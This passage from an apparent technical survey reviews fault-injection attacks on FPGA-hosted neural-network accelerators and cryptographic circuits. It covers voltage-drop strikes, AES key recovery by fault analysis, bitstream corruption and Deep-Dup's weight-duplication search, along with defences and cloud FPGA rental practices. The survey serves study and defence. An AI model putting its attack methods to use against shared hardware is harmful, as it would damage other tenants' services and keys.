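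Attacks with physical access give some idea of the effort needed for more complete targets. Yan and colleagues list three that recovered weights with 10,000 to 60,000 runs each. If a sensor on the chip again needed 62.5 times as many, it would take about 625,000 to 3.75 million runs. This is a crude extrapolation, since the three attacks measured different circuits in different ways.

However, a thief may not need the exact weights. In one of those physical attacks, described by Meyers, Yu and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements to learn about a binarized network, then trained a substitute to behave like it. An attacker on a shared FPGA could in principle recover a network's structure from power supply measurements and train a substitute the same way, if the victim's service answered enough queries.

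## DeepStrike and the causing of arithmetic errors by voltage drops

The attacks described so far only measure the shared power supply. A tenant can also disturb it with a power-wasting circuit, logic built only to draw a large current on command. If the current lowers the voltage far enough, the victim's accelerator stores wrong numbers and may misclassify its inputs.

Results differ on how easily voltage drops cause arithmetic errors. In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) lowered a small network's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points on a development board. In *Neighbors From Hell*, Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020) attacked a network on a much larger chip and found no loss of accuracy at the normal clock speed.

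### How a voltage drop produces a wrong number

Most power-wasting circuits consist of thousands of ring oscillators that share an on-off signal. The 2018 experiments used similar loops as sensors, but here the attacker uses them to draw current. *FPGAhammer* (Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori, 2018) puts the delay around one loop at no more than about 0.3 nanoseconds on an Intel Cyclone V. The loop's output reverses on every trip, so it changes more than 3 billion times a second. An ordinary flip-flop in the paper's victim circuit changes at most once per cycle of a 111 MHz clock, so one oscillator can switch 30 times as often.

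The victim avoids timing faults as long as it meets a condition that Krautter and colleagues write as

t_clk > d_clk2q + d_pMax + t_setup − t_skew

Here t_clk is the clock period, d_clk2q is the time a flip-flop takes to output its value after a clock edge, and d_pMax is the delay of the slowest path through the logic. The signal has to be stable for t_setup before the next edge, and t_skew is the difference between the clock's arrival times at the two flip-flops. A lower voltage lengthens the delays on the right but does not change the clock period.

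The earlier example had a 9-nanosecond path and a 10-nanosecond clock period, which leaves 1 nanosecond of slack, or spare time. The signal arrives late if a voltage drop slows it by more than 1/9, or about 11%. A 7-nanosecond path in the same circuit would tolerate a slowdown of about 43%, so a moderate drop makes signals late only on the longest paths.

In an adder, a late carry corrupts the highest bits, so the error can be large. Adding 1 to 127 should turn 01111111 into 10000000. If the carry has passed through only the lowest five bits when the clock edge arrives, the flip-flops store 01100000, which is 96 instead of 128.

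A sudden load does more harm than a steady one of the same size because it adds an inductive voltage drop to the resistive one. The inductive drop is especially large when thousands of oscillators start together. In *Sensing nanosecond-scale voltage attacks and natural transients in FPGAs*, Zick and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of extreme switching activity on 28-nanometre FPGAs. The voltage swung below and above its normal level by more than ten times what the specification allows.

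After a single sudden start of the oscillators, the voltage on some boards takes about 50 microseconds to recover. Attackers can deepen the drop by repeatedly switching the oscillators on and off at a rate where each change in current reinforces the voltage swing left by the previous one.

Attackers can also waste power without oscillators. *Hacking the Fabric* describes an attack that wrote opposite values to the same memory address through two ports at once, which caused short circuits and heating. *Remote and Stealthy Fault Attacks on Virtualized FPGAs* (2021) used ordinary benchmark circuits and even AES modules, which are harder for a provider to recognise as malicious.

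### Crashed boards and faulty ciphertexts

The first attacks of this kind crashed the whole chip. *Voltage drop-based fault attacks on FPGAs using valid bitstreams* (Gnad, Oboril and Tahoori, 2017) demonstrated this on two generations of FPGAs and on a chip that combines an FPGA with a processor. The crash took a few microseconds, and the system worked again only after someone switched the power off and on by hand. In a shared cloud, every tenant on the chip would lose service. But the attack could not produce wrong results, because the boards always crashed before timing faults appeared in properly designed circuits.

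An attacker can also crash a chip with a fairly small load. In *Stealthy-Shutdown* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2020), the attacker monitors the power supply with ring oscillators and waits until the other tenants are drawing a lot of power. If a board fails at 100 watts and the other tenants briefly draw 90, the attacker needs to add only 10. The group shut down three evaluation boards this way while the boards were running real applications.

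Krautter and colleagues caused faults without a crash. They tested simple adders on five boards from three manufacturers. On four of the boards, they caused faults even in circuits that met the design software's timing requirements. On the fifth, the PYNQ-Z1, which Luo and colleagues later used for *DeepStrike*, faults appeared only in circuits that already violated the requirements, although Krautter's group suspected that they had not found the right way to switch the oscillators.

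They then attacked an AES circuit on a Cyclone V using differential fault analysis. The attacker has the same text encrypted twice, once normally and once with a fault, and compares the results. If a fault changes one byte just before the ninth of the ten rounds, exactly four bytes of the output change. The attacker tries the possible values of the four corresponding bytes of the last round key and discards those that could not have produced the difference. Two suitable pairs of outputs usually leave one candidate, so eight pairs are enough for all 16 bytes.

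On three boards of the same model, the attack recovered between 87.9% and 95.7% of 5,000 random keys. It needed about 18,000 encryptions per key on average, which took 2.3 seconds. The oscillators used 35% to 45% of the chip's look-up tables. Adding oscillators caused more faults, but beyond a certain point fewer of the faults were usable because the disturbance spread to several bytes or rounds.

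A test on a smaller board showed how strongly the result depends on slack. The group filled half the chip with oscillators and varied the clock speed of the AES circuit. They could not cause any faults at 142 MHz, but the fault rate climbed steeply between 145 MHz and 151 MHz, which is about 6% faster than 142 MHz.

### Aiming at one layer

One wrong byte is useful to someone attacking a cipher such as AES, but a neural network adds up so many products that one wrong product may not change its output. The attacker has to cause many errors, preferably in a layer where they affect the output.

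In *DeepStrike*, Luo and colleagues combined a power-wasting circuit with a TDC, the carry-chain sensor from the earlier attacks. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know the network's details and can't see its inputs or outputs. They also assumed that the provider rejects combinational loops, which rules out ordinary ring oscillators, so they built a different oscillator that passes this check.

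The attacker first uses the sensor's readings to learn when each layer starts and how long it takes. The group tested this by recording the readings while running a pooling layer and two convolution layers in sequence. The reading stayed near 90 out of 128 when the accelerator was idle and fluctuated much more during the convolutions than during pooling. Pauses separated the layers.

During the attack, a small circuit monitors a few of the sensor's taps, detects when the network begins to run, and then starts reading a schedule from on-chip memory. Each bit turns the power-wasting circuit on or off for one clock cycle. If the memory is read at 100 MHz, for example, 5,000 zeros followed by a one produce a 50-microsecond delay and then a 10-nanosecond strike. The attacker can target another layer by loading a different schedule.

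DeepStrike attacked LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network with two convolution layers, one pooling layer and two fully connected layers. The network ran on the PYNQ-Z1 with 8-bit numbers and correctly classified 96.17% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. The power-wasting circuit took up 15.03% of the chip's logic slices, and each strike lasted 10 nanoseconds.

The second convolution layer was the most sensitive. Targeting it with 4,500 strikes, which lasted 45 microseconds in total, lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, to about 82%. This drop amounts to roughly 1,400 more wrong answers on the test set.

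For comparison, the group fired strikes at random moments during the run, without using the sensor. These reduced the network's overall accuracy less than the same number aimed at a layer, probably because many fell in pauses or during less sensitive work. This supports the group's main claim that knowing when a layer runs makes the attack more efficient. But the attacker could not choose which digits the network got wrong or what it mistook them for.

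### Why some layers were more sensitive

Running time explains only part of the difference between layers. The second convolution layer is larger than the first and takes longer, so more strikes fit into it. But the first fully connected layer ran longest of all and lost much less accuracy than the second convolution layer under the same number of strikes.

Luo and colleagues looked for the cause in the DSP blocks, the FPGA's built-in arithmetic units. They set up these blocks to add two numbers and multiply the sum by a third, fed them 10,000 random inputs, and switched on the power-wasting circuit for one clock cycle each time. With 24,000 power-wasting cells, nearly every calculation went wrong. If each cell takes one look-up table, that many cells would use about 45% of the look-up tables on a PYNQ-Z1. They expect an attack on a complete accelerator to need far fewer cells, because the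 accelerator's own activity also lowers the voltage.

Some faulty outputs showed no pattern. Others were duplicates, where the block still showed the correct result for the previous input because the new result was not ready. Duplicates do little harm in a long sum. Suppose a layer should add the products 12, 7, 20 and 5 to get 44. If every product arrives one cycle late and the block's previous result was 3, the circuit adds 3, 12, 7 and 20 and gets 42, because the sum gains the 3 and loses the 5.

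The group use the distinction between duplicate and random faults to explain why the fully connected layer lost less accuracy. That layer adds up long series of products, so duplicates have little effect, whereas the convolution layers perform more complex multiplications and may suffer more random faults. This explanation is plausible, but the group measured the two types of fault in a separate test circuit, not inside the layers of LeNet-5.

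DeepStrike also suggests that DSP blocks are vulnerable because designers often run them at twice the clock speed of the surrounding logic to get more work out of them. If the rest of the circuit has 10 nanoseconds per cycle, the blocks have only 5, so a small delay uses up more of their slack.

### No loss of accuracy on a Stratix 10

Boutros and colleagues ran their experiment on an Intel Stratix 10, a high-end FPGA of the kind used in data centres. The victim was MobileNet-V1, which classifies ImageNet photographs. Its accelerator ran at 540 MHz, which was safe according to the design software's timing analysis.

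The attacker had a separate region of the chip, with no logical connection to the victim. The group tried several power-wasting circuits, including some that ordinary bitstream checks would not flag. One misused clock gating, a standard technique that saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of a circuit. When the clock starts again in a large block of logic, the current jumps.

Even the strongest of these circuits did not reduce the network's accuracy at 540 MHz. The group also could not simply make the attack stronger, because the board crashed when more than 87.5% of their ring oscillators were running.

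They then raised the accelerator's clock speed beyond the safe limit, and it could process images 1.18 to 1.31 times as fast without losing accuracy. At 1.31 times the original speed, the clock period is 1.41 nanoseconds instead of 1.85.

The timing margin is the main reason a voltage drop may not cause arithmetic errors. Design software has to guarantee that a circuit works on the slowest chip of its type and at unfavourable temperatures, so on a typical chip most signals arrive earlier than predicted. Boutros and colleagues found a margin of 13% on average, with a range from 5% to 21%. An attacker has to use up this hidden margin as well as any slack that the software reports.

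The network's redundancy also helped. Even a 21% margin would allow a clock only about 1.27 times as fast, so some signals probably did arrive late at the top of the overclocked range. A few wrong products rarely change the network's answer, because the right category only has to score highest. If the two best categories score 8.1 and 5.4, an error that lowers the higher score by 2 leaves the answer unchanged.

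### What could explain the disagreement

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | DeepStrike | Neighbors From Hell |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Zynq-7000 on a PYNQ-Z1 | Stratix 10 |
| Network | LeNet-5, handwritten digits | MobileNet-V1, photographs |
| Victim's clock | Not stated | 540 MHz |
| Timing margin | Not stated | 13% on average |
| Limit on the attack | 15.03% of slices used | Crash above 87.5% of the oscillators |
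| Loss of accuracy | Up to 14 points | None at the safe clock speed |

The size of the network is an unlikely explanation. Recognising digits is the easier task, so one would expect LeNet-5 to tolerate errors better than MobileNet. In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) found that networks with more parameters tended to be more sensitive to faults from low voltage, which also suggests that MobileNet should have been easier to attack.

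Better targeting cannot fully explain the difference either, because choosing the right layer makes each fault more damaging only if the strikes cause faults. The more important question is why a circuit using 15% of a PYNQ-Z1 could make signals arrive late when much heavier loads on the Stratix 10 apparently could not.

The power supply may account for some of this. A small development board may have a weaker supply than a card built for a high-end FPGA, and its voltage may drop further for a given change in current. Neither group tested the same accelerator on both boards, so the size of this effect is unknown.

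The victim's timing margin is probably the biggest factor. Krautter and colleagues' attack failed on the same type of board, which suggests that a PYNQ-Z1 can be hard to attack when the victim meets its timing requirements. *DeepStrike* may have succeeded because it affected fast DSP blocks, whereas the earlier test used adders made from ordinary logic. Luo and colleagues report that their DSP test circuit passed the software's timing check, but they do not give the slack of the complete LeNet-5 accelerator, so it is hard to say how much of the 14-point loss would occur in a more conservative design.

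However, fast DSP blocks are not always easy to disturb. Salami and colleagues studied a commercial Xilinx accelerator whose DSP blocks ran at 666 MHz, twice the speed of the rest of the accelerator. They lowered the supply voltage through the board's regulator to save power, and tested five image classifiers on three ZCU102 boards. Accuracy did not suffer until the voltage fell from the normal 850 millivolts to about 570, a reduction of 33%, and the boards stopped working at about 540.

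These measurements also help explain why so many attacks end in a crash. Only 30 millivolts, less than 4% of the normal voltage, separated the first errors from complete failure. An attacker has to lower the voltage into this narrow range without going below it. The comparison is imperfect because Salami and colleagues held the voltage at each level, while a strike lowers it only briefly. A chip might survive a deep dip of a few nanoseconds but crash if the dip lasted longer, which would favour the short strikes in *DeepStrike*.

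The two results are therefore compatible. A tenant can cause errors in an accelerator that has little timing margin, but a design that keeps to conservative timing limits may be safe from everything except a crash. This gives the victim a simple defence, which is to run the accelerator at a slower clock. In Krautter and colleagues' AES experiment, lowering the clock from 151 to 142 MHz stopped the faults. However, accelerator designers have a commercial reason to run their circuits as fast as possible.

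### Faults while a circuit is loading

An attacker can also corrupt the victim's circuit before it starts to compute. When a new tenant arrives, a reconfiguration manager loads their partial bitstream onto the chip. A voltage drop during loading can flip bits in it, so the FPGA implements a slightly different circuit. The error remains after the attacker switches off the power-wasting circuit and until someone reloads the region, whereas errors caused during normal operation stop when the strikes stop.

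*Hacking the Fabric* tested this on a PYNQ-Z1 by feeding random pairs of numbers to a multiply-accumulate unit. After 1,000 steps, the damaged unit gave 7,673, which was 74% below the correct total. The experiment did not include a complete network, so the effect on classification is unknown, but an error this large on every input would be much harder for a network to tolerate than an occasional fault.

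The attack produced wrong sums only when the bitstream's cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short checksum that reveals changed bits, was off. Bitstreams normally contain this check, but it is off for encrypted bitstreams in this set-up. With the check on, the manager detected the damage and refused to load the file. Even with it off, in 200 attempts the attack affected only one of three simple test designs that made lights blink. The check did not prevent a denial of service, though. One damaged file also kept the others from loading, and power-wasting circuits on as little as 15% of the look-up tables were enough to block the manager.

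In *FLARE*, Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the checksum by attacking the address in the bitstream, which determines the region the manager overwrites. If the address changes, one customer's circuit can be written over another's. The new customer's region then does not work, and the neighbour's circuit gives wrong results. The address takes up only a few words of the file, so the attack lasted 200 microseconds, compared with 40 milliseconds for the earlier one. This makes it harder to catch with monitors that need time to recognise an attack.

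Chaudhuri and colleagues made 10,000 attempts each on a group of adders and on two AES circuits, again on a PYNQ-Z1. The adders consistently gave wrong results. One AES circuit gave wrong outputs after five attempts, while the other was never affected, which they attribute to its position and wiring. The manager reported that the files had loaded successfully. They say this is because the checksum verifies the circuit data but not that the file goes to the right region. A provider could probably close this gap by comparing the address with the customer's assigned region just before writing.

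Both experiments used the same small board and the same open-source manager, which was not designed with security as a goal. A cloud provider would use its own manager, and neither group tested one. There is less evidence from larger hardware, although *Practical Implementations of Remote Power Side-Channel and Fault-Injection Attacks on Multitenant FPGAs* includes attacks on data-centre acceleration cards.

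The victim can also be outside the FPGA. *FPGA-to-CPU Undervolting Attacks* (2022) used FPGA logic to cause errors in software on a processor in the same chip, and crashed the system even more reliably. *Deep-Dup* (2020) targeted data in transit, using power-wasting circuits to corrupt a neural network's weights as they moved from memory to the accelerator.

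## Deep-Dup and the corruption of weights in transit

*DeepStrike* needed 4,500 strikes to lower a small network's accuracy by 14 percentage points, because each strike can corrupt only what the circuit is computing at that moment. *Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2021) instead attacked the weights while the accelerator was copying them from external memory to a buffer on the chip. A wrong weight stays in the buffer until the layer is finished. In the second convolution layer of ResNet-18, where each output map has 56×56 positions, one wrong weight enters about 3,100 sums. On a development board, 26 chosen faults made the larger ResNet-50 misclassify every ostrich image in the test.

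### One package read twice

The weights travel as data packages, one per clock cycle, and a receiver on the chip stores whatever is on its input wires at each tick. On Xilinx FPGAs the clock circuits have their own supply voltage, so a voltage drop in the logic delays the data but not the clock.

Suppose the memory sends seven packages, D1 to D7, and the attacker switches on a power-wasting circuit while D2 is in transit. D2 slows down and occupies the wires for longer, which leaves less time for D3. At the third tick, D2 is still on the wires, so the receiver stores it again in D3's place. D4 arrives on time, so only D3 is lost and the buffer ends up with D1, D2, D2, D4, D5, D6, D7.

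Overwriting one weight can reverse what a kernel does. For example, a row of three weights, −60, 0 and 60, detects a change from dark to bright. It gives 0 on a plain area with pixel values of 100, 100 and 100, and 6,000 on an edge with values of 0, 50 and 100. If a second copy of the 0 replaces the 60, the row gives −6,000 on the plain area and 0 on the edge. In *DeepShuffle* (2024), Luo, Rakin and colleagues found both effects when they compared a layer's output maps before and after the attack. Some features vanished, new ones appeared, and some maps changed in brightness.

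A strike doesn't always produce a duplicate. Rakin and colleagues measured success rates of 84.84% with ordinary ring oscillators and 58.91% with a version that passes the check for combinational loops. The power-wasting circuits took up 13.38% of the FPGA's resources.

### Searching for packages worth hitting

Most packages are not worth hitting. A hundred duplications at random positions lowered the accuracy of VGG-11, an image classifier, from 90.23% to 90.04%. The attacker therefore looks for the positions that solve

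max E[ L( f(x, Ŵ), t ) ], over the possible damaged weights Ŵ

Here x is an input picture, t is its correct category and f(x, Ŵ) is the output of the damaged network. The loss L measures how wrong the output is, and E is the average over the attacker's sample pictures. A common loss for classifiers is −ln of the probability the network assigns to the correct category. This loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

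An untargeted attack averages its objective over pictures of all categories, while a targeted attack uses only pictures of one category, such as ostriches. The targeted objective does not specify what the network should mistake an ostrich for, and it includes no term for preserving accuracy on the other categories.

Earlier attacks on weights used gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Computing them requires a copy of the network. *Deep-Dup* uses differential evolution, which only requires trying positions and observing the loss. Each candidate position is a pair of numbers (p, q), where p gives the layer and q the position within it, both scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who doesn't know the layers uses one number for the position in the whole stream of weights.

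A round of the search starts with z random candidates and the loss that each one causes. For every candidate, the algorithm makes four new ones by combining others. The simplest rule is

p_new = p_a + α(p_b − p_c), with α random between 0 and 1

and the same for q. If the three candidates have p values of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.60 and α is 0.5, the new value is 0.40. Two of the other rules also use the best candidate so far. The algorithm tries the four new positions and keeps whichever of the five, old or new, causes the largest loss. After it has gone through all z candidates, the best one joins the list of positions to hit. The next round looks for another position to add, and the search stops when the damage is large enough.

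An attacker who knows the network can do all this in software on a copy. One who doesn't must run every trial as a real strike on the victim's accelerator while it processes the attacker's pictures. This accounts for strikes that fail, but it is slow. Rakin and colleagues used z = 100 in this case, so a round needs about 400 trials. If each trial uses 25 pictures, as in their untargeted ImageNet attacks, a round takes about 10,000 runs of the network. ResNet-50 took 588 milliseconds per picture on their board, so one round would take about 1.6 hours and 26 rounds about 42 hours.

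### Results in software and on the board

The first table gives the results for an attacker who knows the network. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, so random guessing is 10% accurate, compared with 0.1% on ImageNet.

| Network and data | Weights | Accuracy before | After untargeted attack | Target class misclassified | Overall accuracy after targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
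| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 90.77% | 10.92% (28 hits) | Bird, 99.2% (14 hits) | 21.63% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 132 million | 90.38% | 10.94% (77 hits) | Horse, 98.6% (63 hits) | 23.68% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 2.1 million | 70.79% | 0.19% (1 hit) | Lesser panda, 100% (1 hit) | 8.93% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 11 million | 69.35% | 0.18% (106 hits) | Ostrich, 100% (13 hits) | 34.45% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23 million | 72.97% | 0.19% (175 hits) | Ostrich, 100% (20 hits) | 30.57% |

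The searches behind these numbers ran on an offline simulator that included the chance of a failed strike. Rakin and colleagues describe only the results of attacks made without knowledge of the network as measurements on the FPGA. Those attacks targeted ResNet-50 and YOLOv2, which finds objects in COCO photographs. YOLOv2 is scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, and both missed objects and false detections lower it.

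| Victim on the board | Target | Score before | Score after | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ostrich | 72.97% overall | 46.96% overall, no ostriches recognised | 26 |
| YOLOv2 | All objects | 0.428 | 0.06 | 30 |
| YOLOv2, oscillators that pass the loop check | All objects | 0.428 | 0.14 | 63 |
| YOLOv2 | Person | 0.604 | 0.051 | 20 |
| YOLOv2 | Car | 0.511 | 0.062 | 18 |
| YOLOv2 | Bowl | 0.329 | 0.035 | 15 |
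| YOLOv2 | Sandwich | 0.406 | 0.013 | 6 |

In the paper's best-known result, ResNet-50 failed to recognize any ostrich images after hits on 20 of its 23 million weight packages. The introduction attributes this result to an attacker with no knowledge of the network, but the results section lists it under full knowledge. It also appears to be a software result, as does the single hit that ruined MobileNetV2. The ResNet-50 attack on the board took 26 hits. The figure of 23 million packages is also the number of weights in ResNet-50, although a package can hold more than one weight. The transfer figures for YOLOv2 imply two weights per package.

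The hit counts in the first table are the best of three runs. In a separate test with an 80% success rate per strike, the untargeted attack needed an average of 77 hits on ResNet-20, compared with 28 in the table, and 99 on VGG-11, compared with 77 in the table.

The targeted attacks were not very selective. The attack that made ResNet-50 on the board misclassify ostriches also lowered the model's overall accuracy by 26 percentage points. Ostriches are only one of a thousand categories, so most of that loss came from other categories. A customer who monitored the service would probably notice the drop.

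### Why a few chosen faults do more than thousands of random ones

Trained networks tolerate a lot of random damage. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping the signs of up to 100,000 random weights did not consistently reduce accuracy in many networks, although one well-chosen flip could wreck a kernel. *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation* (Ordoñez and Yang, 2024) cites an experiment in which low voltage caused errors in 30% of the bits in a network's memory, but accuracy fell by only 4.92%.

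One reason is that few weights matter much. *SANAI* (2026) estimated how much damage an attack on each weight of a ResNet-18 could do, and found the damage concentrated in the top 1% of weights. If that also held for VGG-11, a hundred random hits would strike about one important weight. Random errors also partly cancel when a layer adds up its products. A hundred errors of equal size typically add up to about ten times a single error if their signs are random, but to a hundred times if they all have the same sign. The search keeps a hit only if it adds to the loss caused by earlier hits, so it selects errors that reinforce each other.

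A duplicate is a fairly mild fault because it changes a weight only by the difference between that weight and its neighbour. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, half the full range. This probably explains why an earlier attack that flipped bits in memory needed only 28 flips to reduce VGG-11's accuracy to that of random guessing, while *Deep-Dup* needed 77 duplicates. The bit-flip attack required full knowledge of the network, though.

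Compact networks have fewer spare weights to compensate for a damaged one. Rakin and colleagues tested this by doubling the channels in ResNet-20 and VGG-11, which quadrupled their weights. The targeted attack then needed 21 hits instead of 14 on ResNet-20, and 84 instead of 63 on VGG-11. The number of hits rose by only a third to a half, so size is not the only factor in a network's resistance.

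The structure of MobileNetV2 may explain its extreme fragility. In the second convolution layer of ResNet-18, each output map is the sum of 64 kernels' results, so a damaged kernel affects only a small part of the total. Many of MobileNetV2's layers reduce computation by using a single kernel for each map, so damage to that kernel spoils the entire map. The next layer combines this map with many intact ones, which dilutes the error, so the single kernels can be only part of the explanation.

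### What the attack needs from the victim

The attack works only if weights cross the chip's boundary during normal operation, so an accelerator that kept all of them on the chip would not be vulnerable to it. Rakin and colleagues consider that design impractical for the large networks typical of cloud computing, because on-chip memory is limited.

The attacker also has to know when the weights are moving. For YOLOv2, a TDC on the board revealed this because its readings were much steadier during weight transfers than during convolution or pooling. Hitting one package within a transfer is far harder than finding the transfer. Each strike lasted 50 nanoseconds, which is nine cycles if the transfers used YOLOv2's 180 MHz clock, so it is not obvious why a strike would corrupt only one package. Perhaps only the deepest part of the voltage drop caused any delay. An attacker who searches on the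 real accelerator doesn't need to know which weight a strike damages, as long as repeating the strike does the same damage.

Repeatability is therefore the more important assumption. The accelerator reloads its weights for every picture, so the attacker has to repeat all the hits at the same points in the sequence each time. On a busy shared chip, other tenants' memory traffic could delay packages by varying amounts. The tests included only one victim and one attacker.

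An attacker who doesn't know the network must be able to submit labelled pictures and read the output scores. This is realistic if the victim sells access to its network. But the search would get much coarser feedback from a service that returned only the winning category, and a limit on queries would slow the search down.

The board may also matter. Rakin and colleagues used a ZCU104, whose chip belongs to the same family as those in Amazon's F1 servers. Gerber notes in *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments* (2025) that this board connects the power supply of the chip's built-in processor, including the part that handles external memory, to that of the programmable logic. The F1 chip has no built-in processor, so weights would take a different route.

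Gerber tried a similar attack on the same model of board, with an accelerator from AMD running YOLOv3 and a digit recogniser. With 12,000 power-wasting cells, the outputs matched the normal ones bit for bit. With 13,000, the outputs were correct until the board crashed after several seconds. Gerber suspects that the voltage regulator shut itself down for protection. This was not a replication of *Deep-Dup*, because Gerber used a regular pattern of strikes and did not target chosen weights. But even untargeted strikes should change some output bits if they corrupt weights often enough. The failure to change any outputs suggests that the 84.84% success rate depends on the accelerator and the attacker's circuit, and may not carry over to other designs.

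### Defences and their cost

Besides enlarging the networks, Rakin and colleagues tried protecting the most sensitive layers. About 80% of the vulnerable weights that the search found in ResNet-20 were in the first two layers and the last one. Keeping those three layers on the chip raised the number of hits the targeted attack needed from 14 to 29, and similar protection for VGG-11 raised it from 63 to 141. The search found other weights to target, and the defence used up scarce on-chip memory.

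Deep-Dup also tests changing the order in which the weights are transferred as a defense. A fixed new order made no difference, because the attack's search works the same way on any fixed order. With a fresh random order for every transfer, 180 hits still reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 53.3%, compared with 87.9% for hits at random positions. The paper estimates the overhead from earlier work on graph processing, where random shuffling used up to nine times as much energy and cut throughput by a factor of 3.7.

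*DeepShuffle*, by the same four researchers, greatly reduces the overhead of shuffling by reordering whole channels. If a layer produces maps A, B and C and the next layer computes 2A + 5B + 7C, the accelerator can produce them in the order C, A, B and compute 7C + 2A + 5B. The result is the same, but the weights cross to the chip in a different order. The software only changes the order in which it reads the weights and doesn't move them in memory.

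Luo and colleagues tested this defence on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), using a new random order for every picture. Even without the defence, the VTA was harder to attack than a handmade accelerator because it leaves the first and last layers to the processor. The search used only five candidates per round, so it needed more hits than the search in the original paper.

| Network | Accuracy without shuffling | Accuracy with shuffling |
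|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11.98% after 241 hits | 72.8% after 1,000 |
| ResNet-20 | 11.8% after 68 | 11.8% after 456 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.52% after 374 | 60.7% after 1,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22% after 213 | 6.84% after 1,000 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.13% after 2 | 1.88% after 20 |

Luo and colleagues count ResNet-18 among the networks that they defended successfully, but at 6.84% accuracy it is useless as a classifier. The defence is better understood as a way to slow the attack. A thousand search rounds on ResNet-18 take 1.28 million runs, or about a week at the VTA's half a second per picture. A more thorough search, with 500 candidates per round, ruined the shuffled ResNet-20 with 106 hits, but it needed 27 million runs. The paper's reviewers also noted that the protection weakens as the attacker puts in more effort.

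Shuffling increased the running time by between 2.4% and 2.8%. These percentages are low partly because the VTA is slow. For ResNet-18, shuffling took 12.1 milliseconds out of 500. On an accelerator that needed 10 milliseconds per image, the same step would more than double the running time.

Checking the weights after they arrive might be simpler. Ordoñez and Yang describe an existing method that detects flipped bits by checking sums over groups of weights. A duplicated package usually changes such a sum, so the method could probably catch many of *Deep-Dup*'s faults before the layer starts, but neither *Deep-Dup* nor *DeepShuffle* tests it. Ordoñez and Yang's own defence, which recomputes suspicious results in the last layer, would not help if the second computation used the same wrong weight from the buffer.

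## What cloud providers rent out

Almost all of these attacks require the attacker's circuit and the victim's to be on the same chip. No large cloud provider is known to rent out part of an FPGA, so a customer cannot currently rent space on the same chip as another customer's neural network. Amazon and outside researchers have said directly that Amazon does not share its FPGAs between customers. For Microsoft and Alibaba, this is inferred from what they sell.

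| Service | FPGA | Chips per machine | Launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon F1 | Virtex UltraScale+ VU9P | 1, 2 or 8 | Preview in November 2016 | Closed to new users by April 2025 |
| Amazon F2 | Virtex UltraScale+ VU47P | 1, 2 or 8 | December 2024 | Eight regions since November 2025 |
| Azure NP-series | Alveo U250 | 1 to 4 | May 2021 | Retires on 31 May 2027 |
| Alibaba F3 | Virtex UltraScale+ VU9P | Up to 16 | May 2018 | Not on Alibaba's list of retired machines |

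### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents FPGAs as part of a virtual server, called an instance. The 2016 *Developer Preview* of its F1 instances described the FPGAs as "dedicated to the instance" and isolated for use in multi-tenant environments. Multi-tenant here means that customers share a physical server, but each has its own FPGAs.

*Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* lists the sizes of F2, AWS's successor to F1. The largest has 8 FPGAs, 192 virtual processors and 2,048 GiB of memory, and the smallest has exactly an eighth of each. Eight customers could apparently share one server, but each would have a whole FPGA.

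*Sharing, Protection, and Compatibility for Reconfigurable Fabric with AmorphOS* (Khawaja, Landgraf and colleagues, 2018) explains that even a small design takes up an entire F1 chip, and that AWS has to treat the chip as fully occupied even when it is idle. The customer can release the unused part only by giving up the instance. In October 2026, Etim and colleagues wrote that F1 and F2 still gave each FPGA to one tenant at a time, and that their own attack was therefore "not yet directly realizable" there.

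AWS is phasing out F1. Fan (2025) wrote in *AWS EC2 F1 instance is no longer supporrted for new users*, a post to the mailing list of the chip simulator FireSim, that according to AWS support staff, only existing users could still get F1 and F2 would gradually replace it. Another user on the list expected AWS to remove F1 that December. The old web address for F1 now leads to AWS's table of F2 sizes.

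AWS launched the replacement, F2, in two regions in 2024 (*Amazon EC2 F2 instances, featuring up to 8 FPGAs, are generally available*, 2024). It added a one-FPGA size in February 2025 (*Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge*, 2025) and four more regions that November (*Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available*, 2025).

The earlier cloud attacks on AES keys, handwritten digits and the Versatile Tensor Accelerator all ran on F1, so their results may not fully apply to F2. F2 probably has the same basic leak, because its chip belongs to the same UltraScale+ family. But the chip also has 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory, and its power supply may behave differently. Someone would have to repeat the measurements on F2 to know how many traces an attack needs.

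Neural networks may also be less common on F2 than on F1. AWS's *Amazon EC2 F1 Instances Adds New Features and Performance Improvements* (2018) listed machine learning among customers' uses of F1. The F2 product page lists genomics, networking and security, video, data analytics and the testing of chip designs.

### Microsoft, Alibaba and smaller hosts

*New NPv1 virtual machines are now generally available* (2021) announced the general release of Microsoft's rentable FPGAs in May 2021. Machines in this NP-series have one to four Alveo U250 cards, each with one FPGA, and Microsoft lists machine learning inference first among their uses. Even the smallest machine in the series comes with a whole card, though Microsoft does not explicitly state that each card has only one customer.

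AMD describes the Azure platform as having two reconfigurable partitions. It is more likely that one is for the platform's own logic and the other for the customer's than that they are for two tenants. Microsoft's answers to customers' questions fit this, since they describe a component called the PLP that loads automatically and that customers cannot replace.

Microsoft stopped selling one-year and three-year reservations for its NP machines on 2 April 2026 and will shut down all remaining ones on 31 May 2027. The alternatives it recommends all have GPUs.

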